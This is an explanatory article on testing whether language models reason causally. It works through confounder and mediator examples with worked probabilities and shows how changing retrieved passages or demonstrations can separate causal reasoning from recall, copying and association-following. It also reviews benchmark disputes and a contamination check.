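# Testing whether language models reason causally by changing retrieved text and in-context examples

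## Causal answers, recalled answers and text supplied in the prompt

People ask large language models many causal questions, such as whether a treatment works, why sales fell, or what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. The models often answer correctly, but since 2023 researchers have disagreed about what the correct answers show. One way to find out is to change the text supplied with a question and check whether the model's answer changes as it should if the model is reasoning causally.

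In 1986 Charig and colleagues published success rates for treating kidney stones with open surgery and with percutaneous nephrolithotomy (PCNL), a newer and less invasive procedure. Suppose someone gives a model those figures and asks which treatment would clear more stones if every patient received it. The usual answer is open surgery. A model could infer this from the figures by taking into account that doctors gave the two treatments to different kinds of patient. It could also recall the answer, because the study is a stock example in statistics teaching. Or it could repeat a sentence from a passage in the prompt, such as "open surgery is the more effective treatment". Someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which of these happened.

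### Associations, causes and graphs

An association is a statistical link between two things, which may exist without either causing the other. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives dentists a made-up example in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. An intervention sets a variable from outside, such as by giving bookshelves to randomly chosen patients. It is written do(X), while X alone means that the value is only observed. Bashir and colleagues define a cause as something that changes an outcome when it is perturbed, and by that definition bookshelves do not cause the lower rate of gum disease.

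Socioeconomic position produces the link between bookshelves and gum disease. Richer and better-educated people buy more books and also see the dentist more often. This makes socioeconomic position a confounder, a common cause that links two variables even where neither causes the other. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly cause which. Here, arrows run from socioeconomic position to both bookshelves and gum disease, with none between bookshelves and gum disease. Leaving out that arrow is also a claim, that neither directly causes the other, and the data alone cannot prove it.

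A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces part or all of its effect. For example, exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol. A collider is a common effect of two variables, as body weight is of diet and exercise. Glymour (2026) gives both examples in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* and also shows how a collider can mislead. Early Covid-19 studies relied on testing data, and severely ill people and healthcare workers were more likely to be tested. This selection made working in healthcare look protective against severe Covid among the people tested.

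### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts causal questions into three levels, each with its own notation, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

Questions of association, written P(y | x), ask how probable y is given that we observe x. A shop can estimate from sales records alone how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss. Questions of intervention, written P(y | do(x)), ask how probable y would be if we made x happen, such as what would happen if the shop doubled its price. Old sales records don't settle this, since the price may have gone up in the past for reasons that also changed what customers wanted. Counterfactual questions, written P(y_x | x′, y′), ask how probable y would have been under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.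 An example is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Even a well-run experiment leaves this open, because nobody can rerun the same afternoon without the aspirin. A model of the world that is enough to answer one kind of question is also enough to answer the kinds listed before it, but Pearl argues that the reverse fails however much data one collects.

The kidney-stone figures, which Glymour reprints, show how far P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) can come apart.

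| Stones cleared | Open surgery | PCNL |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones (under 2 cm) | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large stones (2 cm or more) | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

(The reprint has 235 in one cell, but its own percentage and total require 234.)

PCNL has a higher success rate across all patients, but open surgery has a higher success rate for both small and large stones. This reversal occurs because doctors chose open surgery more often for large stones, which are harder to clear. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the PCNL patients. Stone size is a confounder because it influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

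The bottom row gives P(success | treatment). To get P(success | do(treatment)), one takes the success rate within each size group and weights it by how common that size is among all 700 patients, whatever treatment they had. With Z for stone size, the formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Small stones make up 51% of the total and large stones 49%. Weighted by these shares, the success rate for open surgery is 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0%, or about 83.3%, and the rate for PCNL is about 77.9%, which reverses the ranking.

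This calculation assumes that stone size is the only confounder. Pearl points out that for a graph of this shape, where the third variable affects both of the others and the treatment affects the outcome, no pattern in the data could contradict the assumptions. They have to come from outside the data. The adjusted figures are also averages, so they don't answer the counterfactual question. If PCNL failed to clear a particular patient's stone, 83.3% is not the chance that open surgery would have cleared it, because the failure is evidence about that patient.

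### What the weights store and what the prompt supplies

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model learned from its training text. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes this knowledge as implicit, which makes it hard to update or trace to a source. The prompt is the text the model receives when it is used, and it can differ from one question to the next without changing the weights. Bansal and Agarwal (2026), in *Beyond the Parameters*, divide the prompt's contents into what the user or developer writes and what a search system fetches.

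Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Bansal and Agarwal credit to Lewis and colleagues (2020), fetches text for a language model to use when answering a question. Before any questions arrive, the developer splits a collection of documents into chunks and runs each through an embedding model, which turns it into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, a retriever picks the few chunks that match it best. Some retrievers compare the lists of numbers, others compare words, and many do both. The system then gives the language model the chosen chunks along with the question. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) uses P(y | x) for the probability that a model on its own gives answer y to question x, and P(y | x, d) for the probability when the model also has a retrieved document d.

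The retriever selects text by its similarity to the question, which has little to do with causal relevance. A search on kidney-stone treatments could return the bottom row of the table above as easily as the two rows that matter.

Few-shot prompting also puts text before the question, in this case a handful of solved examples, or demonstrations. Brown and colleagues (2020) are usually credited with showing that large models can pick up a new task from such examples with no change to their weights. A retrieved passage supplies facts that may bear on the question, while a demonstration mostly supplies a pattern to follow, including the form of the answer and perhaps the steps towards it. A demonstration also contains the answer to a different question, and a model may repeat that answer.

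The word "retrieve" causes confusion because researchers use it for getting information from both a model's weights and external documents. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) examines whether models can reliably reach facts they already store, and leaves out external retrieval. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark built from news too recent for the tested models' training, uses the word in both senses. It describes "level-1" causal reasoning as retrieving causal knowledge from the parameters and the context, rather than deducing it. It is safer to use "recall" for answers from the weights, "retrieved text" for passages fetched from outside, and "copying" for repeating something in the prompt.

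*To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) shows that recall and copying can compete. The researchers took factual questions that their models could answer from memory, such as which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (Antarctica), and added a sentence that stated a false answer as fact. The instructions told the models to copy an answer from the context if one was there, and they almost never produced the true answer. The researchers then added a fixed vector, designed to suppress use of the context, to the models' internal activity at an early layer. On one benchmark, this restored the true answer on at most 66% of the questions for Gemma2-2B and 25% for the smaller OLMo-2-1B. An answer copied from the prompt is therefore no evidence that the weights lack the fact. That conclusion also applies to the large models of 2026, but the percentages should not be carried over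 to them, because all three models in the study have only one or two billion parameters.

### The dispute of 2023

In May 2023 Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan released *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest models at the time, on causal discovery (working out which variable causes which), counterfactual questions and judgments about what caused a particular event. *GPTEval* (2023), a survey of such assessments, reports that the two models beat earlier systems by a wide margin on the first two tasks. *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (2024) quotes the claim by Kıcıman and colleagues that methods based on these models "outperform state-of-the-art causal algorithms in graph discovery and counterfactual inference".

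Other results from the same year suggested the opposite. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023), also from May, tested whether models could tell if one event in a text caused another. On one dataset, GPT-4 labelled far too many pairs as causal. It found 95% of the causal pairs, but only 27% of the pairs it labelled causal were correct.

The best-known objection is in *Causal Parrots* (August 2023), where Zečević, Willig and colleagues argue that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are reciting causal facts from their training text. Their example is altitude and temperature. A scientist can measure both in many places and infer that altitude affects temperature. A language model doesn't need the measurements, because Wikipedia already states the conclusion. They also give a formal argument for their thesis.

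The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zečević and colleagues write that their findings do not contradict those of Kıcıman's group, which they say had itself acknowledged an early version of the parrot idea as a reasonable explanation of what it saw. Both sides accepted that the models often answered correctly. Where the correct answers came from was an open question, and Yu, Chen and colleagues still called it controversial a year later in *CausalEval* (2024).

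Higher scores could not settle whether language models reason causally. Kıcıman and colleagues reported high accuracy on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a set of 108 pairs of variables. Each pair comes with measurements, but in the usual test a language model sees only the variable names, such as "altitude" and "temperature". Without the data, the model can infer a direction only from what is already in its weights. Zečević and colleagues conclude that high accuracy here does not show a capacity for causal inference. They also note that the dataset's creators do not guarantee that every answer is correct. The objection to the test seems right, but it does not show that models are incapable of causal inference.

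Worked examples in the prompt make the scores even harder to interpret. Zečević and colleagues also asked 20 questions of the type "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 45% correctly without examples and 100% after seeing a few. OPT, a model from Meta, rose from 20% to 80%, but it had developed a strong tendency to give every question the same one-word answer, and answering "yes" every time scores 75% on this test. They concede that, even for GPT-3, the examples make it impossible to tell whether the model understood the task or copied the steps shown.

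Models have improved enormously since then, but the problem remains. CLadder, a 2023 program that generates yes-or-no causal questions complete with graph and probabilities, was hard for models at the time, but current reasoning models regularly score above 90% on it. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, still think the models have most likely learned surface patterns in the generator's output. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, similarly complain that most studies look only at the final answer, many use multiple-choice questions that invite shortcuts, and few check how misleading information affects a model.

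*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder and the work of Kıcıman's group also lack a comparison of the same problem in different contexts. This comparison is useful because the model's weights stay fixed while the text varies, so any difference between answers beyond random variation must come from the text.

The kidney-stone table can be reused with every number unchanged. The prompt now says that a coin toss decided each patient's treatment and that the rows stand for light and heavy bleeding during the operation, which the choice of treatment affects. Bleeding is therefore a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect being asked about. The right comparison is in the bottom row, where PCNL has the higher success rate, 82.6% to 78.0%. A model that recalls the famous example will still answer "open surgery". Neither version contains a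 sentence naming the better treatment, so a model cannot copy the answer from the prompt. A model that works from the causal structure should switch to PCNL, but so should one that has only learned to read the bottom row whenever a prompt mentions a coin toss. A single pair of questions will not distinguish between these two models.

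## Writing down what each explanation predicts

Researchers have to write down what each explanation predicts before they run the test, because once they have seen a model's answers, they can explain almost any of them as causal reasoning or as copying. Suppose a model answers "open surgery" to both versions of the kidney-stone problem. A researcher who expected causal reasoning might decide that the sentence about the coin toss was unclear and keep rewording it until the model switched to PCNL. The published result would then look like a success.

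Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such choices can matter. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned earlier, on language models. The versions differed in features such as the model family, the system prompt, the question and the handling of outliers. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have picked versions showing human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. Each extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers can leave runs out of a paper without saying so.

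Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, which means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. For tests that change the context, the registration would contain the exact model version and every prompt word for word, including the demonstrations. It would also describe the document collection, how the retriever ranks documents, and how the researchers will handle refusals. Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot runs, because they may have kept the final one for giving the expected answer.

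*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) adds a safeguard suited to a field where new models come out often. The researchers tried their protocol on 14 existing models, registered it on 25 March 2026, and then ran it on six models released after that date, so they could not have tuned their prompts to those six.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

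A test of this kind needs two types of prediction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language software, covers both. In its invariance tests, the researcher changes something irrelevant and expects the same answer. In its directional expectation tests, the researcher changes something relevant and expects the answer to move in a stated direction.

For causal questions, a change is relevant only if it alters the causal graph or the probabilities. Renaming the variables alters neither, so a model that works only from the graph and probabilities must give the same answer after renaming. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) states this condition formally. Adding a paragraph about the hospital's car park should not change the answer either. Reversing an arrow in the graph can reverse the correct answer, as it did in the kidney-stone problem.

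Invariance tests alone are not enough, because a model that answers "yes" to everything passes all of them. Failing one is more informative, but it doesn't identify the cause. *LGMT* (2026) rewrote logic problems without changing their logic and found that six models often changed their answers, particularly when the rewrite altered the symbols or the conclusion. A model might change its answer because it was recalling something about the old wording, or because the new wording was harder to read.

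### One sentence that reverses the answer

This example uses invented names so that no model can have read about the drug. A thousand patients have Haddow fever, and half of them take a drug called sorvel. Doctors record whether each patient has a high level of brennol, a substance in the blood that makes recovery less likely. X = 1 if the patient took sorvel, Z = 1 if brennol was high, and Y = 1 if the patient recovered.

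| Patients who recovered | Took sorvel | Did not take sorvel |
|---|---|---|
| Low brennol (Z = 0) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| High brennol (Z = 1) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All patients | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

The prompt gives this table and says that no other factor influenced both who took sorvel and who recovered. It then asks, "Would more patients recover if everyone took sorvel than if nobody did?" The prompt also contains one of these two sentences:

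- Confounder version: "Patients' brennol levels influenced whether they took sorvel."
- Mediator version: "Taking sorvel influenced patients' brennol levels."

In the confounder version, the arrow runs from Z to X. Sorvel looks bad in the bottom row because 80% of the patients who took it had high brennol, compared with 20% of the others. The adjustment formula from the kidney-stone example corrects for this, with a weight of one half for each brennol group:

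P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

Sorvel raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, so the correct answer is "yes".

In the mediator version, the arrow runs from X to Z. If everyone took sorvel, 80% of patients would have high brennol, and if nobody did, 20% would. Those are now the right weights:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

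P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

These are the figures in the bottom row, and the correct answer is "no". At any brennol level, sorvel still adds 10 points. But it also moves 60% of patients from low brennol to high, and each of them loses 50 points, an average loss of 30 points across all patients. The total effect is therefore a loss of 20 points.

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) shows that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided that the action does not change the sizes of the subgroups. Sorvel changes how many patients are at each brennol level in the mediator version but not in the confounder version, so only in the mediator version can it help at both levels and still harm patients overall.

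Pearl's back-door criterion is a general rule for choosing between the rows. The rule is to adjust for a single variable Z if X does not affect Z, directly or indirectly, and Z blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Such paths carry association that X did not cause. Applying the rule requires only the graph, so a test writer can work out which row holds the answer before choosing any numbers. Pearl suggests checking this with a guessing game, in which one person simulates a randomised trial on the graph and another predicts whether its result will agree with the subgroups or with the total. The same simulation would catch mistakes in a test's answer key.

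Psychologists have run a similar test on people. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2001), in *Estimating causal strength*, gave students a two-page list of 80 fruit samples and asked whether irradiation improved the fruit. Irradiated fruit did better overall but worse on each page. Students who were told that the pages showed two types of fruit, which irradiation was expected to affect differently, rated its effect at −4.33 on average, on a scale from −10 to +10. Students who were told that the pages differed only in which investigator had examined the samples gave an average rating of +5.17. Everyone saw the same list, so the instructions must have produced the difference.

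A second experiment suggests some caution in interpreting failures. Waldmann and Hagmayer showed students 80 patient cards one at a time, and half of the students read an extra sentence hinting that the drug might affect men and women differently. The sentence lowered the ratings, as it should have, when the cards were sorted by sex (1.6 with the sentence and 4.9 without), but it made no reliable difference when they were shuffled. The students may well have known which comparison to make and found it too much work. A language model could fail in the same way, which is a good reason to give it a finished table rather than a thousand patient records.

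### What five kinds of answerer would do

A model that reasons causally should answer "yes" to the confounder version and "no" to the mediator version. Imagining five answerers that each use a single method helps us predict what other models would do.

- The causal reasoner works out the answer from the graph and the numbers.
- The recaller answers from what training stored about the things named.
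- The copier repeats the answer of the demonstration that most resembles the question.
- The association follower reads the bottom row.
- The repeater restates whatever conclusion the retrieved passage gives.

The copier is modelled on a finding in *Z-ICL* (2022). When a demonstration closely resembled the test question, the models tended to repeat the demonstration's answer, whether or not it was right.

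The starting prompt is a fuller form of the confounder version, so that each method has something to work on. It keeps the numbers but uses familiar names, with an antibiotic in place of sorvel, pneumonia in place of Haddow fever, and blood pressure in place of brennol. It also includes a retrieved passage concluding that the treatment helps and a demonstration about another treatment with the answer "yes". The table shows the effect of making one change at a time to this prompt. Bold marks an answer that differs from the starting one.

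| Change to the starting prompt | Causal reasoner | Recaller | Copier | Association follower | Repeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Invented names replace the familiar ones | yes | **guess** | yes | no | yes |
| An irrelevant paragraph is added | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The arrow runs from X to Z instead of Z to X | **no** | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The demonstration's answer is "no" | yes | yes | **no** | no | yes |
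| The passage concludes that the treatment harms | yes | yes | yes | no | **no** |
| Doctors treat mostly patients with Z = 0 | yes | yes | yes | **yes** | yes |

The starting prompt separates only the association follower from the rest, so a "yes" there provides very little information. Each later change affects only one answerer, except the irrelevant paragraph, which should affect none of the five. If a model's answers change when that paragraph is added, the researcher can see how much they vary for no good reason and judge the other changes against that variation.

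In the last row, 80% of patients with Z = 0 take the drug, as do 20% of those with Z = 1. The overall recovery rates become 80% with the drug and 40% without, but the adjusted rates are still 65% and 55%. Only the association follower changes its answer, from "no" to "yes".

Reversing the arrow is the only change in the table that alters the causal reasoner's answer, and that answer has to be compared with the one it gives to the starting prompt. The association follower also answers "no" after the reversal, because the totals in the bottom row have not changed, so a researcher who asked only the mediator version would mark it correct. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of statistical pitfalls, has a similar problem in its items on Simpson's paradox (the reversal seen in the table of recovery rates). In all five of its datasets for this paradox, a drug looks beneficial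 overall but harms every age group, and the model earns credit for adjusting. A model that always adjusts would do well on these items without using the graph.

The table doesn't cover every kind of model. A model that relies on recall might respond to invented names by applying the textbook lesson that the subgroup results are the right ones to trust, and so still answer "yes". Reversing the causal arrow would expose this, but renaming would not. Another model might have learned to adjust for anything that came before the treatment, and would get both versions of the sorvel problem right for a poor reason.

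Another of Pearl's graphs would reveal whether a model relies on that rule. Suppose that one gene raises brennol and makes patients more likely to take sorvel, while an unrelated gene raises brennol and lowers the chance of recovery. Brennol is now a collider on the path between sorvel and recovery, and adjusting for it opens a path that is otherwise blocked. The bottom row is therefore correct even though brennol came before the treatment. Pearl notes that this graph could have produced the same data as the other two, so a test could include it without changing any of the numbers.

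Real models may also mix methods. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) fixed the pass criteria in advance and asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to reason about worlds with altered laws of physics. In the hardest world, none of the 15 runs passed. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the size wrong because they reverted to real physical laws. A yes-or-no question would not have revealed these errors.

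It is therefore better to ask for the two recovery rates as well. The sorvel example then needs a small change. Because exactly half of the patients have high brennol, a model that takes an unweighted average of the two rows also gets 0.65 and 0.55, the correct figures for the confounder version. If 30% of patients had high brennol, the correct figures would be 0.75 and 0.65, but the unweighted averages would stay the same.

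### Pair accuracy and copy rate

The two versions of the sorvel problem form a minimal pair because they differ in one causally relevant statement and have opposite correct answers. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) also pairs similar questions that have opposite answers. Pair accuracy is the share of minimal pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. Before this idea was applied to causal questions, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) gave a model credit for a set of slightly altered examples only if it got every one right.

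A model that always answers "yes" gets one question right in every pair, so it scores 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs. A model that guesses at random also scores 50% on single questions but gets both right in a quarter of pairs. *MME* (2023), a benchmark that asks two yes-or-no questions about each image, uses the same two baselines. More generally, a model that answers "yes" with probability p whatever the question scores 50% on single questions and p(1 − p) on pairs, which is at most 25%.

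The recaller, the copier, the association follower and the repeater all give the same answer to both versions, so each scores 50% on questions and 0% on pairs. Pair accuracy distinguishes them from the causal reasoner, but the other rows of the table are needed to distinguish them from each other. A model that always changes its answer the wrong way also scores 0% on pairs, just like one that never changes its answer, so researchers should report how often each of the four combinations of answers occurs.

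Pair accuracy depends partly on ordinary accuracy. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) suggests judging it against the scores that are possible at a given accuracy. If a model gets a share *a* of single questions right, its pair accuracy is at most *a*, when its mistakes fall in the same pairs, and at least 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative), when they fall in different pairs. At 80% accuracy, the range is 60% to 80%. If mistakes were independent and equally common in both versions, pair accuracy would be 64%.

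Copy rate is how often a model repeats a demonstration's answer when that answer is wrong for the test question. Repeating a right answer doesn't count, because the model may have worked it out. Other papers measure copying differently. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) uses the share of all predictions that match the latest demonstration's label. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) reports copying errors as a share of all errors.

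The three measures can give different figures for the same answers. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, each with one demonstration whose answer is right for 50 questions and wrong for the other 50. A model repeats the demonstration's answer on 45 of the questions where it is right and 15 of those where it is wrong. The model's copy rate, as defined here, is 15 out of 50, or 30%. It matches the demonstration on 60% of all questions, and 15 of its 20 errors, or 75%, repeat the demonstration's answer.

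None of these figures proves that the demonstration caused the errors. With only two answers, any mistake on a question where the demonstration is wrong looks like copying, and a model that guesses has a copy rate of about 50%. Researchers have to compare the copy rate with how often the model makes the same mistakes without the demonstration.

### How much a result favours one explanation

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither.

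To use it, researchers must turn each explanation into a probability, which means deciding how often a causal reasoner would slip. Suppose they expect it to get 90% of single questions right, with independent mistakes. It would then get both questions in a pair right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.25 for guessing. One correct pair therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.81 / 0.25, or about 3.2 in favour of causal reasoning. A pair with at least one mistake has a ratio of 0.19 / 0.75, or about 0.25, which favours guessing about four to one. If the pairs are independent, the ratios multiply, and for k correct pairs out of n the result is

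LR = (0.81 / 0.25)^k × (0.19 / 0.75)^(n − k)

Eight correct pairs out of ten give a ratio of about 780 in favour of causal reasoning over guessing. The odds after the test are this ratio multiplied by the odds that someone gave before it, so a sceptic who began at 20 to 1 in favour of guessing should end at about 39 to 1 in favour of causal reasoning. The ratio would be too high if the ten pairs were near-copies of one another, since a model that got one right would probably get them all right.

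The likelihood ratio compares only the two explanations used to compute it. A model that adjusts for everything that came before the treatment would do as well on these ten pairs as a causal reasoner, so the ratio between those two explanations is exactly 1. It would still be 1 after a thousand more pairs of the same kind, but a few questions using the graph with the two genes could change it.

Researchers have to fix the 90% before they see the results. Suppose a model gets five pairs out of ten right. That is twice what guessing would produce on average, but the ratio is about 0.37, which slightly favours guessing over a causal reasoner that gets 90% of single questions right. A researcher who had already seen the result could instead assume that a causal reasoner gets only 71% of single questions right, the rate that best fits five pairs out of ten. The same answers would then give a ratio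 of about 4.2 in favour of causal reasoning.

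## Choosing questions that memory cannot answer

Changing the context reveals little about a model that can already answer the question from memory. If a model is given a report on smokers' health and then answers that smoking causes lung cancer, the report may not have affected its answer.

When a model can recall most of the answers in a test, its score can hide how much retrieved passages help it on the rest. Suppose that passages raise its accuracy from 50% to 80% on yes-or-no questions whose answers it cannot recall. If it recalls 90% of the answers in a test, adding the passages raises its score only from 95% to 98%. If it recalls none, they raise its score from 50% to 80%, even though it uses them equally well in both tests.

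Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, took 100 causal relations from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web, and asked models whether each one held. With three demonstrations and no other context, GPT-4o answered "yes" to 98% of the questions. Adding scenarios that strengthened the relations could barely raise that figure, which reached 99.8%, while scenarios that weakened them lowered it to 60%. Contexts that go against a model's memory are therefore more informative, but the remaining "yes" answers are still ambiguous. For example, light rain in a city with good drains is unlikely to cause a flood, but a careful reader could still say that rain causes flooding in general.

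As a precaution, researchers can ask each question several times without the context and drop the ones that the model always answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. If they drop only the questions that it always answers correctly, they keep those for which the model has stored a wrong answer, and the context then has to override that answer rather than supply a missing one.

Researchers can also guard against recall when they write the questions. They can ask about events that happened after the model was trained, give the variables invented names, or pick relations whose occurrences in the training text they have counted.

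### News from after the training cut-off

Chi and colleagues built CausalProbe-2024 from recent news. They distinguish two levels of causal reasoning, inspired by Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Level 1 is the quick retrieval of causal knowledge from the model's weights or the prompt. Level 2 is slower and uses both sources to deduce causal knowledge, including knowledge that is new to the model. They hypothesized that language models could manage only level 1, so scores should fall on text that the models had never seen.

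The questions are based on articles that the BBC and the Guardian published between 1 January and 29 April 2024. The training data of the four tested models ended earlier, between September 2021 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and August 2023 (Claude 3 Opus). GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the questions. For the easy set, it imitated an older collection of causal questions. For the hard set, it summarised an article, listed causes and effects from it, made up some false pairs, and turned the true and false pairs into multiple-choice questions. Each set has 3,461 questions with short background passages.

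The table shows the percentage of correct answers without retrieval, next to the scores on three other benchmarks. COPA and e-CARE contain everyday causal questions written by people, and ChatGPT generated the scenarios in CausalNet.

| Benchmark | Source text | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | before 2011 | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | before 2020 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
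| CausalNet | from ChatGPT | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe, easy | 2024 | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | 2024 | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

Claude 3 Opus scored 99.1% on COPA, but 75.8% on the easy set and 69.2% on the hard set. Chi and colleagues conclude that fresh text was the main cause of the drop, and that the models were therefore capable only of level 1. But the two sets also differed from COPA in other ways.

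Both CausalProbe sets come from the same articles, so they are equally fresh, yet all four models scored 5 to 7 points lower on the hard set. That difference must come from how GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions, including the made-up pairs. The older benchmarks also differ in difficulty. COPA and e-CARE both predate the four models' cut-offs, but Claude scored 13 points lower on e-CARE than on COPA, a bigger drop than the 10-point drop from e-CARE to the easy CausalProbe set. Chi and colleagues write that scores fall steadily as the text gets fresher, but in their own table three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, which uses older text.

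Mistakes in the answer key explain little of the shortfall. Volunteers checked 260 of the hard questions, three people to a question, and at least two of the three agreed with the key on 232 of them. On those 232, Claude 3 Opus scored 73.3% and Llama 2 scored 54.7%, slightly below its score on the full set. In a screening round, 17 volunteers, all researchers, averaged 87% on 20 hard questions, higher than either model's score.

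It is much less clear that the model lacked level-2 reasoning. The background from the article that comes with each question may state the cause. Under Chi and colleagues' definitions, finding a cause in the prompt is level 1, so a model could do very well on these questions without level-2 reasoning. A low score could also come from poor reading.

A better comparison would apply the same method to old and new articles. Romanou and colleagues (2023) came closer to this and found, according to Feng and colleagues, that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal relations between real events after January 2022 than on those between earlier events. Even then, a new event may not involve a new causal relation. A model trained without any text about a particular flood in 2024 was still trained on accounts of many other floods, a problem Chi and colleagues acknowledge. Current models were also trained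 on text from well after April 2024, so the questions in CausalProbe-2024 are no longer new to them, and the scores above describe only the models of 2023 and 2024.

### Min-K% figures that point the other way

Chi and colleagues also checked the freshness of their questions with Min-K% Prob, a method for guessing whether a model trained on a given text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced it. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The method selects the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

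Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers the selected tokens, and E is their number. An unseen text probably contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, so a low average suggests that the text is new, while a high average suggests that the model trained on it. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes another detection method, also associates a higher average with training data.

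Chi and colleagues report the negative of this average, so larger values should mean fresher text, but they write that smaller values indicate better freshness. For Llama 3 8B and k = 20, their figures are 12.21 for COPA, 12.98 for e-CARE, 9.45 for CausalNet, and 7.29 and 7.77 for the easy and hard sets of CausalProbe. These figures imply that the least likely fifth of the tokens typically had a probability of about 1 in 200,000 in COPA and 1 in 1,500 in the easy set. By the original definition, COPA therefore appears less familiar to the model than CausalProbe.

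The mistake may come from a change of sign in the original paper. Shi and colleagues use log probabilities in their formula but negative log probabilities in their algorithm, so a high score in the algorithm means the text is new. The appendix by Chi and colleagues combines the formula with the algorithm's rule.

The corrected reading does not show that the models had seen the articles, since Llama 3 8B's training data ended nine months before the first one came out. Length is a more likely explanation, because COPA's questions are only a sentence or two long. Shi and colleagues found that short texts are harder to classify, and *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) notes that the original method depends on length and gives unstable scores on short texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's prose may also be easier for Llama 3 to predict than human writing, which would fit the low figure for CausalNet. The method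 is also fairly weak. In Shi and colleagues' tests, it ranked a text from the training data above an unseen one about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The publication dates are much better evidence that the models had not seen the questions.

### Relations counted in the training text

A text's publication date doesn't show how often the causal relation it describes appears in a model's training text. Feng and colleagues could measure this for two models, OLMo-7B-Instruct and BLOOM-7b1, because the developers had published the training text. In OLMo's training text, the exact phrase "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" appears 99 times.

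The researchers asked the models about relations in both directions ("Does X cause Y?" and "Does Y cause X?"), grouped the relations by how often they appeared, and compared the groups' accuracy. For 1,900 relations from ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.87 for OLMo and 0.90 for BLOOM. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy rose with every step up in frequency. These correlations are between group averages, so they don't measure how well frequency predicts the answer to a single question.

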